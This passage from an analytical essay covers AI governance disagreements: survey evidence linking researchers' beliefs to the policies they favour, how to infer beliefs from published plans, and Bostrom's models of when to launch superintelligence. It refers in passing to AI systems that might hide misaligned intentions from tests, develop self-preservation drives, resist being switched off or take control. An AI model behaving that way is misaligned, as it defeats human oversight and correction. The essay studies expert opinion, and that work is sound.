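"Superintelligence", by contrast, acquired legal weight. On the day of the Astra launch, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. According to BillTrack50's summary, a 2025 Senate bill had described AGI in nearly the same way. If Brockman was right about Astra, OpenAI had arguably just released something that the Sanders and Casar bill, as summarised, would ban. When the sponsors introduced the bill three weeks later, Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported that it covered systems that exceed human ability. Fortune may have been paraphrasing loosely, but with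 penalties of up to 20 years in prison, developers would want to know whether the ban also covers systems that only match human ability.

The bill would also prohibit any system with one of six "precursor" traits, including the ability to automate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that this would outlaw AI already in use, since the bill's sponsors say that today's models can automate research. Someone who regards automated research as the dangerous step could accept that argument and see it as a reason to pass the bill. That person and Reason would disagree about when to stop, and agreeing on definitions would not resolve their disagreement.

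### How to draft a crux map

Each question or claim on a crux map should therefore describe something people could observe or a decision someone could make. The table lists possible replacements for contested terms.

| Contested question | Possible replacement |
|---|---|
| Will we have AGI by 2030? | By the end of 2030, will an AI system learn to handle complex travel bookings from ten examples? |
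| Is AI a normal technology? | By 2035, will most hospitals let AI prescribe drugs without a doctor's approval? |
| Should there be a pause? | Should the United States prohibit training runs above a stated size, even if China does not? |
| Is alignment solved? | Which tests must an AI system pass before it may run a power grid unsupervised? |
| Will there be an existential catastrophe? | How likely is extinction? How likely is a permanent loss of human control with survivors? |

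Even concrete questions need careful wording. The joint essay's example of a simple errand is booking a flight to Paris "reliably". In a footnote, the authors compare AI with a travel agent, who might choose an inconvenient departure time but wouldn't send a customer to London by mistake. The comparison makes "reliably" much clearer, but they would still need to say how many mistakes in a thousand bookings are too many.

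Drafting nodes as questions that observation can settle has two drawbacks. The question is usually narrower than the worry behind it, and some beliefs give no reason to expect anything unusual until it is too late. For example, someone who expects a misaligned system to hide its intentions expects the same reassuring test results as someone who thinks the system is safe.

Values are also hard to map. Chalmers accepts that banning a word as basic as "good" can make a real dispute impossible to state. A map made up only of observables and decisions cannot include the judgement that permanent dictatorship would be worse than a small chance of extinction. Such judgements need their own nodes, written in openly evaluative language.

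Vague wording can also help keep a coalition together. Marcus and Sanders could both sign a call for a pause, but probably not one that specified when the pause would end and whether it would bind China. An organiser collecting signatures therefore has good reason to leave those details out, but an analyst needs them to find the crux.

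## Do AI researchers' beliefs about the technology predict the policies they favour?

If a belief is a crux for many people, those who hold it should tend to favour different policies from those who don't. A survey can check this if it covers both the belief and the policy and someone compares each person's two answers. Most surveys of AI researchers don't include that comparison.

### Why two averages are not enough

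In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Among respondents, 38% gave at least a 10% chance that AI able to outperform people at every task would have extremely bad long-run effects, such as human extinction. Asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make them "feel most optimistic for humanity's future", 35% of respondents chose slower progress and 39% chose faster.

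The two percentages don't show whether the 38% and the 35% are mostly the same people or mostly different people.

| Overlap between the two groups | Worried researchers who want slower progress | Other researchers who want slower progress |
|---|---|---|
| As large as possible | 92% | 0% |
| What chance would produce | 35% | 35% |
| None | 0% | 56% |

Distinguishing these cases requires a cross-tabulation, which counts how many people gave each combination of answers. The paper's main results don't include one, but the data should allow it because every participant received the question about long-run effects.

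Older surveys have similar gaps. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues reported machine learning researchers' 2019 views on governance in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, and published the same people's forecasts in a separate paper. In a 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues summarise, 36% of language-technology researchers agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, but the result doesn't connect that belief to any policy. Schuett and colleagues (2023) asked 51 experts about 50 things that developers of AGI should do, but not about the beliefs behind their answers.

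A good test also needs controls, meaning comparisons between people who are alike in other relevant ways, and it has to allow for beliefs that matter only in combination. An analyst could fit an equation such as

support for delay = a + b × danger + c × feasibility + d × (danger × feasibility) + controls,

where danger is how hard a person thinks alignment is, and feasibility is how likely they think an international agreement is to hold. In the earlier table of four worlds, delay was worthwhile only when alignment was hard and an agreement was feasible, so the effect would appear mainly in d. Looking at one belief at a time can hide this. If only 10% of researchers think an agreement would hold, then even among those who think alignment is hard, only about 10% will favour delay. Danger would look like a weak predictor when it is in fact half of the argument.

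### Field's survey of 111 experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked the same people about their beliefs about AI and the policies they favour. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that supported his work. He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The 111 participants rated nine statements he had drawn from interviews with other AI experts. The table gives six of them, with each group's average on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

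| Statement | Share who agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
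| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field identifies two worldviews based on which statements respondents tended to agree with together. People who see AI as a controllable tool think that it will have no goals of its own, that people can turn it off, and that the risks are overstated. People who see it as an uncontrollable agent expect it to develop drives of its own and think researchers should be concerned. At least 20% of respondents must have agreed with a statement from each worldview, since 77% thought researchers should be concerned and 43% thought the risks were overstated.

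Participants chose when "we should build AGI": never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, or as fast as possible. People with the tool view wanted AGI sooner. On whether people can always turn AI off, those who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 and those who wanted it never built averaged 1.8. Field describes the link between preferred timing and views on the seriousness of AI risk as one of the strongest in his data.

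We would expect this if control were a crux for many researchers. But Field reports correlations without adjusting for other factors, and a preferred date for AGI isn't a policy. Someone might want AGI to come late and still oppose a treaty because they expect other countries to cheat.

The groups are also very small. Field's percentages for each occupation are consistent with a total of 86 people, of whom eight would be safety researchers. Every average in the safety column is a multiple of one-seventh, so the column probably covers only seven people.

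Field also found that many experts didn't know basic ideas in AI safety. One is "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Only 21% said they knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

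He suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with this literature than from disagreement with it. The evidence for that is thin. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that view. The correlation could also arise because people who already find a danger plausible have more reason to read about it. The Harvard audience does fit his suggestion, since those who knew least about the arguments changed their estimates most.

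### AGI believers who want speed

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on the largest survey to link a belief with a preference. The team ran the survey in the summer of 2024 and first reported on it in *Visions, values, voices* (2025). Of the 4,260 AI paper authors whose answers they analysed, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% neither agreed nor disagreed.

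Researchers who thought AGI inevitable were much more likely to agree that "AI should be developed as quickly as possible". The difference is statistically significant, but the team charts the raw answers without controlling for other factors. Those who thought AGI inevitable were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their biggest worry about AI (5% to 1%), while sceptics were more likely to name hype (10% to 2%).

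So the belief that AGI is inevitable goes with both a greater wish for speed and more worry about catastrophe. This may be because "inevitable" combines two ideas. A person who thinks AGI is technically possible may fear it and want to slow down, while a person who thinks nobody can prevent it may see no point in slowing down. The founders of Anthropic reasoned the second way when they decided to build advanced AI themselves. Enthusiasm for AI could also explain the result, since an enthusiast may both expect AGI and want it soon. O'Donovan and colleagues did not define AGI, and they acknowledge that respondents will have understood the term differently.

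Only 3% of their respondents named existential risk as their greatest worry, which they present as a corrective to the attention such risks receive. This is consistent with the 2023 survey, in which 38% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. A person can put the risk of extinction at 10% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. The probability estimates are more useful for choosing between plans, because a small chance of an enormous loss can determine the choice even if it is nobody's greatest worry.

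### Agreement about the danger, disagreement about the remedy

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere, conducted in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the group was split over "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments if AI crossed them. Almost all favoured more transparency.

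Their objections to red lines were mostly about whether such limits would work. One said that the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it tracks the danger. Another expected verification to be "a nightmare". A third thought that AI might pass any threshold set today without much happening, in which case the ban would have blocked progress for nothing. A survey that measured only how dangerous people think AI is would miss these beliefs about the available options.

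Field and colleagues grouped the answers on each subject by type of employer, but didn't compare participants' views of the risk with their views on red lines. With 25 participants, a table comparing the two would have had very few people in its cells anyway.

Public statements have the opposite weakness, because everyone who signs supports the same policy. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Signatories gave different reasons in their published comments. Shengjia Zhao wrote that AI is close to exceeding the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Laura Weidinger wrote that if AI will be as transformative as electricity, society should be deliberate about introducing it. To learn which beliefs predict signing, someone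 would have to ask the same questions of colleagues who didn't sign.

### What group results leave out

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of experts on AI. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the panel was widely divided in 2025 over whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter at 30%. These forecasts may or may not be related to the policies the experts support. To find out, someone would have to compare the two for each expert.

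Polls of the public have the same limit, because percentages for whole groups can't show which beliefs lie behind each person's answer. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls in which 55% to 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The employees who signed the statement on pacing also want the option of slowing down, but perhaps for different reasons. Their statement concerns automated AI research, while a member of the public might be more worried about jobs or misinformation.

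### Correlations that come from group membership

Even a proper cross-tabulation can mislead. Suppose there are 100 safety researchers and 100 engineers, and in each group, people who think AI is hard to control are no more likely than their colleagues to want a slowdown.

| | Think AI is hard to control | Of these, want a slowdown | Of the others, want a slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | 80 | 90% | 90% |
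| Engineers | 20 | 30% | 30% |
| Both groups together | 100 | 78% | 42% |

In the combined sample, the belief seems to raise support for a slowdown by 36 percentage points, although it makes no difference within either profession. The professions might differ because of their training, their friends or their employers. Similar group differences could explain part of the link between beliefs and preferred dates in Field's data, since his safety researchers differed sharply from everyone else in both. They made up less than a tenth of his sample, though, so they probably don't explain all of the link.

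Comparing people only within professions has a drawback too, because it removes any effect that beliefs have on policy views through choice of career. For example, some people may have become safety researchers because they thought AI was hard to control. Surveys that follow people from before they choose a job would help to show whether the beliefs came before the career.

Some studies control for people's characteristics but not for their beliefs about the technology. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) relates views on how governments should treat AI systems that might have experiences to people's age, gender, religiosity, politics and use of AI. It treats their views of the risks and benefits as outcomes too, rather than as possible reasons for the policies they favour. Its findings also give a reason not to substitute public surveys for surveys of researchers. Religious members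 of the public were more likely than others to support banning such systems, whereas religious AI researchers were more likely to want governments to encourage them.

### Which comes first, the belief or the policy?

A correlation between people's beliefs about AI and the policies they favour does not show which led to the other. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) analyses a public survey with a Bayesian network, a model that gives the probability of one answer once another is known. Among people who thought current regulation was not strict enough, 59.8% were strongly concerned about AI becoming uncontrollable, compared with 28.7% of those who thought regulation was appropriate. Fear could lead people to want stricter rules, but people who already distrust technology companies might want stricter rules first and then find warnings about uncontrollable AI convincing.

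Researchers' policy preferences could also shape their beliefs. Someone who wants to keep building AI has a motive to conclude that people can always turn it off. Kahneman's remark that people believe the reasons because they believe in the conclusion applies to engineers as much as anyone. Asking about beliefs before policies in a survey doesn't solve this, because most respondents formed both long before they took it.

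### Who answers, and what they are asked

Most researchers who receive these surveys don't reply.

| Survey | People approached or eligible | People who took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 2,652 | 524 | 20% |
| Michael and colleagues, 2022 | 6,323 | 327 | 5% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 99,516 | 5,318 | 5% |
| Field, published 2025 | 1,090 | 111 | 10% |
| Field and colleagues, interviews in 2025 | 182 | 25 | 14% |

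O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, ignored an invitation to a survey by AI Impacts, the group behind the 2023 study. She told Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that such surveys may attract junior people and those "keen to have their voices heard". Grace and colleagues checked for such bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates. That is reassuring about the average answers, but less so about the link between beliefs and policies. If people with strong and consistent opinions are the most likely to reply, a survey will find tighter clusters of opinion than exist.

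Vague survey questions make it hard to tell which policies researchers and the public favour. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favour "slowing or stopping" frontier AI development. Like "pause", that phrase covers policies whose advocates disagree with one another. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), members of the public rate how far they agree that "AI requires regulation", a statement compatible with nearly every plan except the most hands-off.

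The same questionnaire measures risk on a single scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk", so someone who expects a great deal of both has no good answer to choose. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey by Bao and colleagues in which 40.9% of 2,352 AI scientists were in this group. On the single scale, they would probably land in the middle, next to people who expect little of either, although the two groups may want very different policies.

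A question meant to measure someone's belief can instead measure what they expect other people to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a report on its expert panel, presented one result as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. The panel had instead predicted what share of its own members would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid, and the average prediction was 23%. A panelist could predict 23% and still be nearly certain that those members would be wrong. The institute corrected the wording after readers noticed the error.

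### Changing one belief at random

An experiment could avoid several of these problems. Researchers would first ask participants how likely an international agreement is to hold and whether they would support one specific treaty. They would then randomly assign half the participants to read evidence that inspectors can find hidden data centres, and the other half to read something unrelated of the same length. Everyone would then answer both questions again. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be similar in profession and prior enthusiasm.

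Suppose the evidence raises people's average estimate of the chance that an agreement would hold by 20 percentage points, and raises support for the treaty by 5. Each extra point in that estimate would then add about a quarter of a point of support. This calculation is valid only if the evidence affects support through that belief alone. A frightening story about an AI takeover would be a poor choice because it could change people's views on timing and danger and their trust in companies all at once.

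None of these surveys of researchers did this. Field's survey came closest, by randomly assigning each participant one of four texts to read. Three were warnings, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Participants were slightly more concerned after reading, but the data were too weak to show that the texts were the cause. Each warning also bears on several beliefs, and Field reports changes in those beliefs but not in views about when to build AGI.

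He takes the small changes as evidence that the two worldviews are robust. But only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so the test could easily have missed a real effect. An experiment would need about 1,560 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support from 50% to 55%. O'Donovan and colleagues had enough respondents for that. A third group could test whether causation runs the other way, from policy views to beliefs about risk. Its members would write a short case for a randomly chosen policy, and the researchers would then check whether the members' risk estimates had moved to match.

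## Can an author's beliefs be read back from a plan?

Someone drawing a crux map of published plans usually has only the texts, whereas a survey researcher can ask people directly what they believe. The mapper has to infer which beliefs and values could have produced each recommendation. Often several different combinations could have, which is called underdetermination.

### One inequality, several unknowns

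In the earlier calculation, delay is the better choice when (p − q) × L is greater than D. The boundary between the two recommendations is therefore

(p − q) × L = D, or p − q = D / L.

An author who recommends delay reveals only which side of this boundary they are on. When D is 2, a person with L = 100 needs delay to lower the risk by more than 2 percentage points, while a person with L = 1,000 needs it to lower the risk by more than 0.2 points. Both may recommend delay, although their estimates of the risk can differ widely. The last two columns show how high the risk must be before each would recommend delay.

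| Loss in a catastrophe (L) | Reduction needed, in points | Risk needed if delay halves it | Risk needed if delay removes a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 4% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.4% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.04% | 0.2% |

A reader who knows only that an author wants delay can't tell whether that author puts the risk at 0.5% or at 50%. The reader also can't tell whether the author thinks delay does little harm or thinks extinction is especially terrible, because only the ratio of D to L matters. Two people who differ in this way may have the same ratio, and will then agree about every choice of this kind.

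A plan does rule out some beliefs. An author with L = 100 who recommends delay must put the risk above 2%, because even eliminating a smaller risk would not justify the delay. A published risk estimate rules out more beliefs. If an author with the same L puts the risk at 20% and still wants to proceed, they must expect delay to remove at most a tenth of that risk, or they are using a different decision rule.

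### Different beliefs behind the same recommendation

Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 99.999999% and wants developers to abandon the technology now, according to TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gives AI a 10% to 20% chance of taking control, which he called a "wild guess" in an interview described by Nolan (2025) in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. Hinton nevertheless signed the 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) similarly notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that some advocates of a halt regard superintelligence as almost certain doom, while others think a one-in-ten chance of annihilation is reason enough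 to stop.

People who support the same measure may fear different things. The 2025 statement, which Gizmodo quotes, lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to extinction. Its signatories include Steve Bannon, an ally of President Trump, and Susan Rice, who worked for Presidents Obama and Biden.

Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, asked early signatories of the 2023 pause letter why they had signed. They emailed 143 people, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 of the contributors. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. Their worries included misinformation, unhealthy attachment to chatbots, lost jobs and the concentration of power, but they shared the view that AI was developing too fast. This was a student project with a small and self-selected sample, so it can't show how common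 each motive was among the letter's 50,000 signatories. But even a few clear cases show that we can't tell from a signature which belief led someone to sign.

### The same estimate, different recommendations

Hinton told his interviewer that he was in the "unfortunate position" of agreeing with Elon Musk about the 10% to 20%. Musk, whose companies build advanced AI, had accepted Hinton's figure in 2024, but TechRadar quotes him as adding that "the probable positive scenario outweighs the negative scenario". Their estimates don't match exactly, since Musk was talking about the end of humanity and Hinton about a takeover, and Hinton has also said that his own estimate would be above 50% if he ignored what other people think. Still, nobody could have predicted from the shared figure that Hinton would call for a ban and Musk would carry on building.

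Beliefs about what others will do can divide people in the same way. Yampolskiy replied that if Musk was worried about competitors getting there first, it made no difference who got there first. Dario Amodei has publicly put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Fortune (2026). That is higher than Hinton's estimate, yet Amodei runs a company whose founders thought that somebody would build powerful AI regardless. In Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, warns that superintelligence without better alignment would mean a permanent loss of control.

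People can also disagree about whether delay lowers the risk. Bostrom's model counts only the interests of people alive today, who would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, because of the medicine it might develop. On these numbers, launching at once is better than never launching unless the risk of killing everyone exceeds about 97%, since a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth roughly 40 years. Bostrom then uses the model to work out how long to wait, given that people keep dying of ordinary causes while safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give these waiting times for an initial risk of 20%.

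| Share of the risk removed each year | Best time to wait |
|---|---|
| 0% to 1% | None |
| 10% | 8.1 months |
| 50% | 2.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years |
| 99% | 9.5 months |

The values and the initial risk are the same in every row of the table. Even a precise recommendation can reveal little about the beliefs behind it. In the table, someone who wants to wait eight or nine months might expect research to remove either 10% or 99% of the risk each year. If research achieves nothing, the best choice in the model is to launch as soon as possible, whether the initial risk is 1% or 95%.

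Delay could even increase the risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a pause in which a laboratory stops advancing but the danger from its current position continues. If safety research makes no progress during the pause, the pause only adds exposure to that danger. In the terms used above, q is then higher than p, so delay isn't worthwhile however large L is. Someone who believed this could be as frightened as Yampolskiy and still oppose a temporary pause.

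### A 1% chance and a 25% chance

The sceptic in the 2023 forecasting project wanted the same policy response whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%, and had evidently thought about this boundary, at least informally. If delay halves the risk and L is 100, the gain from delay is 0.5 at a risk of 1% and 12.5 at 25%, so someone weighing costs against benefits should proceed at 1% and delay at 25%. To delay in both cases, they would need an L above 400, or they might follow a threshold rule with a limit below 1%. Such a rule fits the forecaster's explanation that both chances are "too damn high".

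Rosenberg and colleagues quote similar comments from others in the sceptical group. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another objected to the group's name because they were also concerned about the risk.

This weakens the claim that risk estimates drive plans, because a difference between two estimates matters only if someone would switch plans somewhere between them. The forecaster who made the remark would choose the same plan at any risk from 1% to 25%. The two groups' medians, 0.12% and 20%, would both justify delay for anyone with an L above about 3,300 who thought that delay would halve the risk.

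The remark is more convincing about whether to act than about how much to give up. Halving a 25% risk is worth 25 times as much as halving a 1% risk, so a person could want some response to both but accept a ten-year halt only for the larger one. The forecaster didn't name a policy. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* similarly argues that even a 1% chance of soon developing a technology we can't be confident of surviving calls for urgent precautions. It doesn't specify what form those precautions should take, which is what transition plans disagree about.

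A plan's author may also have no firm estimate to recover. Axios points out that inside an AI lab, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments shouldn't rely on such numbers at all. If someone who accepts that argument writes a plan, an analyst who infers a value of p from it would be attributing to them a belief that played no part in the plan.

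### Agreeing on a measure without agreeing on reasons

Lawyers have long worked with agreements of this kind. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes how people settle legal controversies by agreeing on a result and a fairly narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on fundamental principles. When they can't agree on an abstraction, they move to something more specific. Sunstein considers such agreements an important source of social stability and a way for people who disagree to show each other respect.

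In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) applied the idea to AI policy, to encourage cooperation between researchers who focus on present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those who focus on the long-term dangers of advanced AI. They recommend such agreements when the underlying dispute is hard to resolve and a shared practical problem is urgent. For example, both groups could support limits on AI systems that shape people's behaviour and values. The first group might be concerned about commercial surveillance today, and the second might fear that a single generation could use the technology to make its values permanent. The joint policy list by the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams is the same type of agreement.

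*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) adds that opponents can agree on how to reduce their uncertainty. For example, experts who disagree about how dangerous it is to release models openly have still largely agreed to measure the danger as marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what already exists.

The main objection is that these agreements can break when circumstances change. Stix and Maas concede that they may be "brittle", because nobody has established where the agreement ends. Suppose two people support a pause and both think it would halve the risk, but one puts the risk at 20% and the other at 5%. With L = 100, the pause gains 10 by the first estimate and 2.5 by the second. If the harm from delay rises from 2 to 3, perhaps because a rival country is catching up, the second person will drop out and the first will stay, which nobody could have predicted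 from their joint statement.

Supporters of the 2025 statement could also split over its requirement for a scientific consensus on safety before the prohibition is lifted. That consensus might satisfy a signatory who fears extinction. It would do less to reassure one who fears economic obsolescence, because a perfectly controllable system could still make human workers unnecessary.

This objection is more serious for measures that depend on lasting agreement. A decades-long halt needs its supporters to keep agreeing as the evidence changes, whereas a whistleblower protection law can remain largely effective even if its original backers fall out. Stix and Maas themselves regard such agreements as a "stopgap". They warn that settling early on one policy could cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to a policy they preferred. They also warn against agreeing only on vague principles,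 which leaves the parties with neither a clear policy nor an open debate about their differences.

### Plans written to persuade

Inferring beliefs from a plan assumes that the text states what its supporters want. Almost none of the signatories in Struckman and Kupiec's study had much hope of a six-month pause, and some didn't think it was the right step. The technology executive Alessandro Perilli said he had neither expected nor hoped for one, and the computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". They signed mainly to get the attention of regulators and the public, or to give companies an excuse to slow down. An analyst who took the letter literally would conclude that the signatories believed a six-month pause was achievable, a belief many of them rejected.

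A confident tone is also weak evidence of what an author believes. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) examined manifesto-style documents by MIRI, by the investor Marc Andreessen and by DAIR, a research institute critical of the AI industry. These camps disagree widely, yet all three documents present AI's course as already determined. If manifestos generally sound certain, that tone may come more from the genre than from how confident their authors are.

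Other views are missing from a plan because the author had no room for them or chose to set them aside. Bostrom points out that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, although they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. A reader of the treaty alone might conclude that they never want it built. Haggstrom, who fears an AI catastrophe, describes Bostrom's own paper as mostly in favour of rushing ahead. But Bostrom introduced the paper online with a warning that it leaves out important factors, including the interests of future generations, that anyone choosing the best timeline overall would have to consider.

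### What would narrow the possibilities

Authors could make their beliefs much easier to recover by publishing three things that most plans leave out or state only vaguely.

**Conditions for abandoning the plan.** A recommendation shows only which side of the boundary its author is on. If the author also states when they would change it, their beliefs at that point lie exactly on the boundary. Suppose someone expects delay to halve the risk and would stop supporting delay once the risk fell below 4%. At 4%, delay would cut the risk by 2 percentage points, so L must be 50 times D for that person. The 2025 statement makes broad scientific consensus a condition for lifting the prohibition, but doesn't specify how broad it would have to be.

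An author's ranking of second-best options can reveal beliefs that their first choice doesn't. Suppose two authors both want an international halt. If other governments refused, one would want the most careful country to race ahead, and the other would want their own country to stop alone. The first is probably more worried about who builds superintelligence, and the second about anyone building it. A list of rejected alternatives wouldn't reveal this difference unless each author also said which alternative was least bad.

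Each recommendation an author gives for an additional scenario narrows the possible range of L relative to D. If an author expects delay to halve the risk, and would delay at a risk of 20% but proceed at 3%, L must be between 10 and about 67 times D. If they would also delay at 5%, L must be between 40 and about 67 times D.

These answers would also fit someone who refuses any risk above 4%. An analyst could check for this by keeping the risk at 5% and asking what the author would do if the downsides of delay were ten times as large. Someone who weighs the risk against those downsides would now proceed, while someone with a fixed limit would still delay.

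## How much of the disagreement is about values?

Two people can agree on every forecast and still recommend opposite plans because they care about different things. Crux maps often omit these differences in values. For example, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* identifies three cruxes that separate the experts' positions: how far AI capabilities will develop, how fast AI will spread through the economy, and how much AI will speed up its own development. Those are sensible questions for explaining when people expect AGI, but recommending a plan also requires judging whose interests count and how much risk is acceptable.

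### Bostrom's case for an early launch

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only people alive today, a perspective Bostrom calls "person-affecting". About 170,000 people die every day, so he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and therefore 1,400 more years of life instead of 40.

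If the launch comes after t years, the average person alive today can expect to live another

E(t) = 40 × (1 − s) + 1,400 × s × (1 − p) years.

Here s is the chance of surviving until the launch, and p is the chance that the launch kills everyone. Waiting lowers p, because safety research continues, but it also lowers s.

Suppose p starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Launching at once gives an average of 1,120 years. Waiting ten years would cut the risk to 7%, but 22% of the people alive today would die of other causes first, lowering the average to 1,023 years. The best wait is therefore only the eight months given earlier, after which the risk is still almost 19%.

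Bostrom then varies the value judgements. One is discounting, or caring less about a year of life because it is further in the future. Another is attitude to risk. He points out that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it at once, which suggests that extra years matter less to someone who already has many. The table adds these judgements one at a time, with the same 20% risk falling by a tenth each year.

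| Value judgement | Best wait |
|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 8.1 months |
| Later years count less, by 3% a year | 2.6 years |
| In addition, life after the launch is twice as good | None |
| In addition, extra years matter less in a long life | 1.1 years |

Discounting matters even more when the choice is between launching now and never launching. Under Bostrom's formulas, a 3% annual discount rate lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to 44%.

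The best launch date also depends on a person's age. If all years count equally, someone with ten years left should want an immediate launch, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait about four years. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favor an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose.

His advice is to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it, when researchers have the real system to study. In one version of the model, where AGI would normally take five years and the initial risk is 20%, the best course is to reach AGI immediately, if possible, and then wait 1.3 years. He finds a pause relatively attractive when a leading developer uses its own lead to pause. He is more worried about an international prohibition, which might become permanent.

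### Counting future generations

In 2003, by contrast, Bostrom took an "impersonal" perspective, which also counts people who might live in the future, and found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

A small addition to his 2026 model shows how quickly the answer changes. Let V be the value of all future generations, measured in years of life for each person alive today. Suppose that these generations will exist as long as humanity survives, with or without superintelligence. Launching now with a risk x is then worth (1 − x) × (1,400 + V), and never launching is worth 40 + V. Launching is better only when

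x < 1,360 / (1,400 + V).

The last column of the table gives the best wait when the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year.

| Value of future generations (V) | Highest acceptable risk, now or never | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 8 months |
| 1,400 | 49% | 7 years |
| 14,000 | 9% | 28 years |
| 140,000 | 1% | 56 years |

Someone with V = 1,400 values humanity's whole future only as much as the extended lives of people alive today, yet would wait ten times as long as someone who ignores the future. V could be far higher than any value in the table. One of Bostrom's conservative estimates is that 10^16 people could still live on Earth, or 1.25 million for each person alive now. If each of those future lives counted for 80 years, the highest acceptable risk would be about 1 in 74,000.

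This calculation leaves out the other dangers that superintelligence might remove. If humanity had a 10% chance of dying out without it and none after a successful launch, someone with a very high V would accept a risk of up to about 10%. The factual question of how dangerous the world is without superintelligence therefore matters much more to people who care about future generations. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and concluded that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

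### Objections and replies

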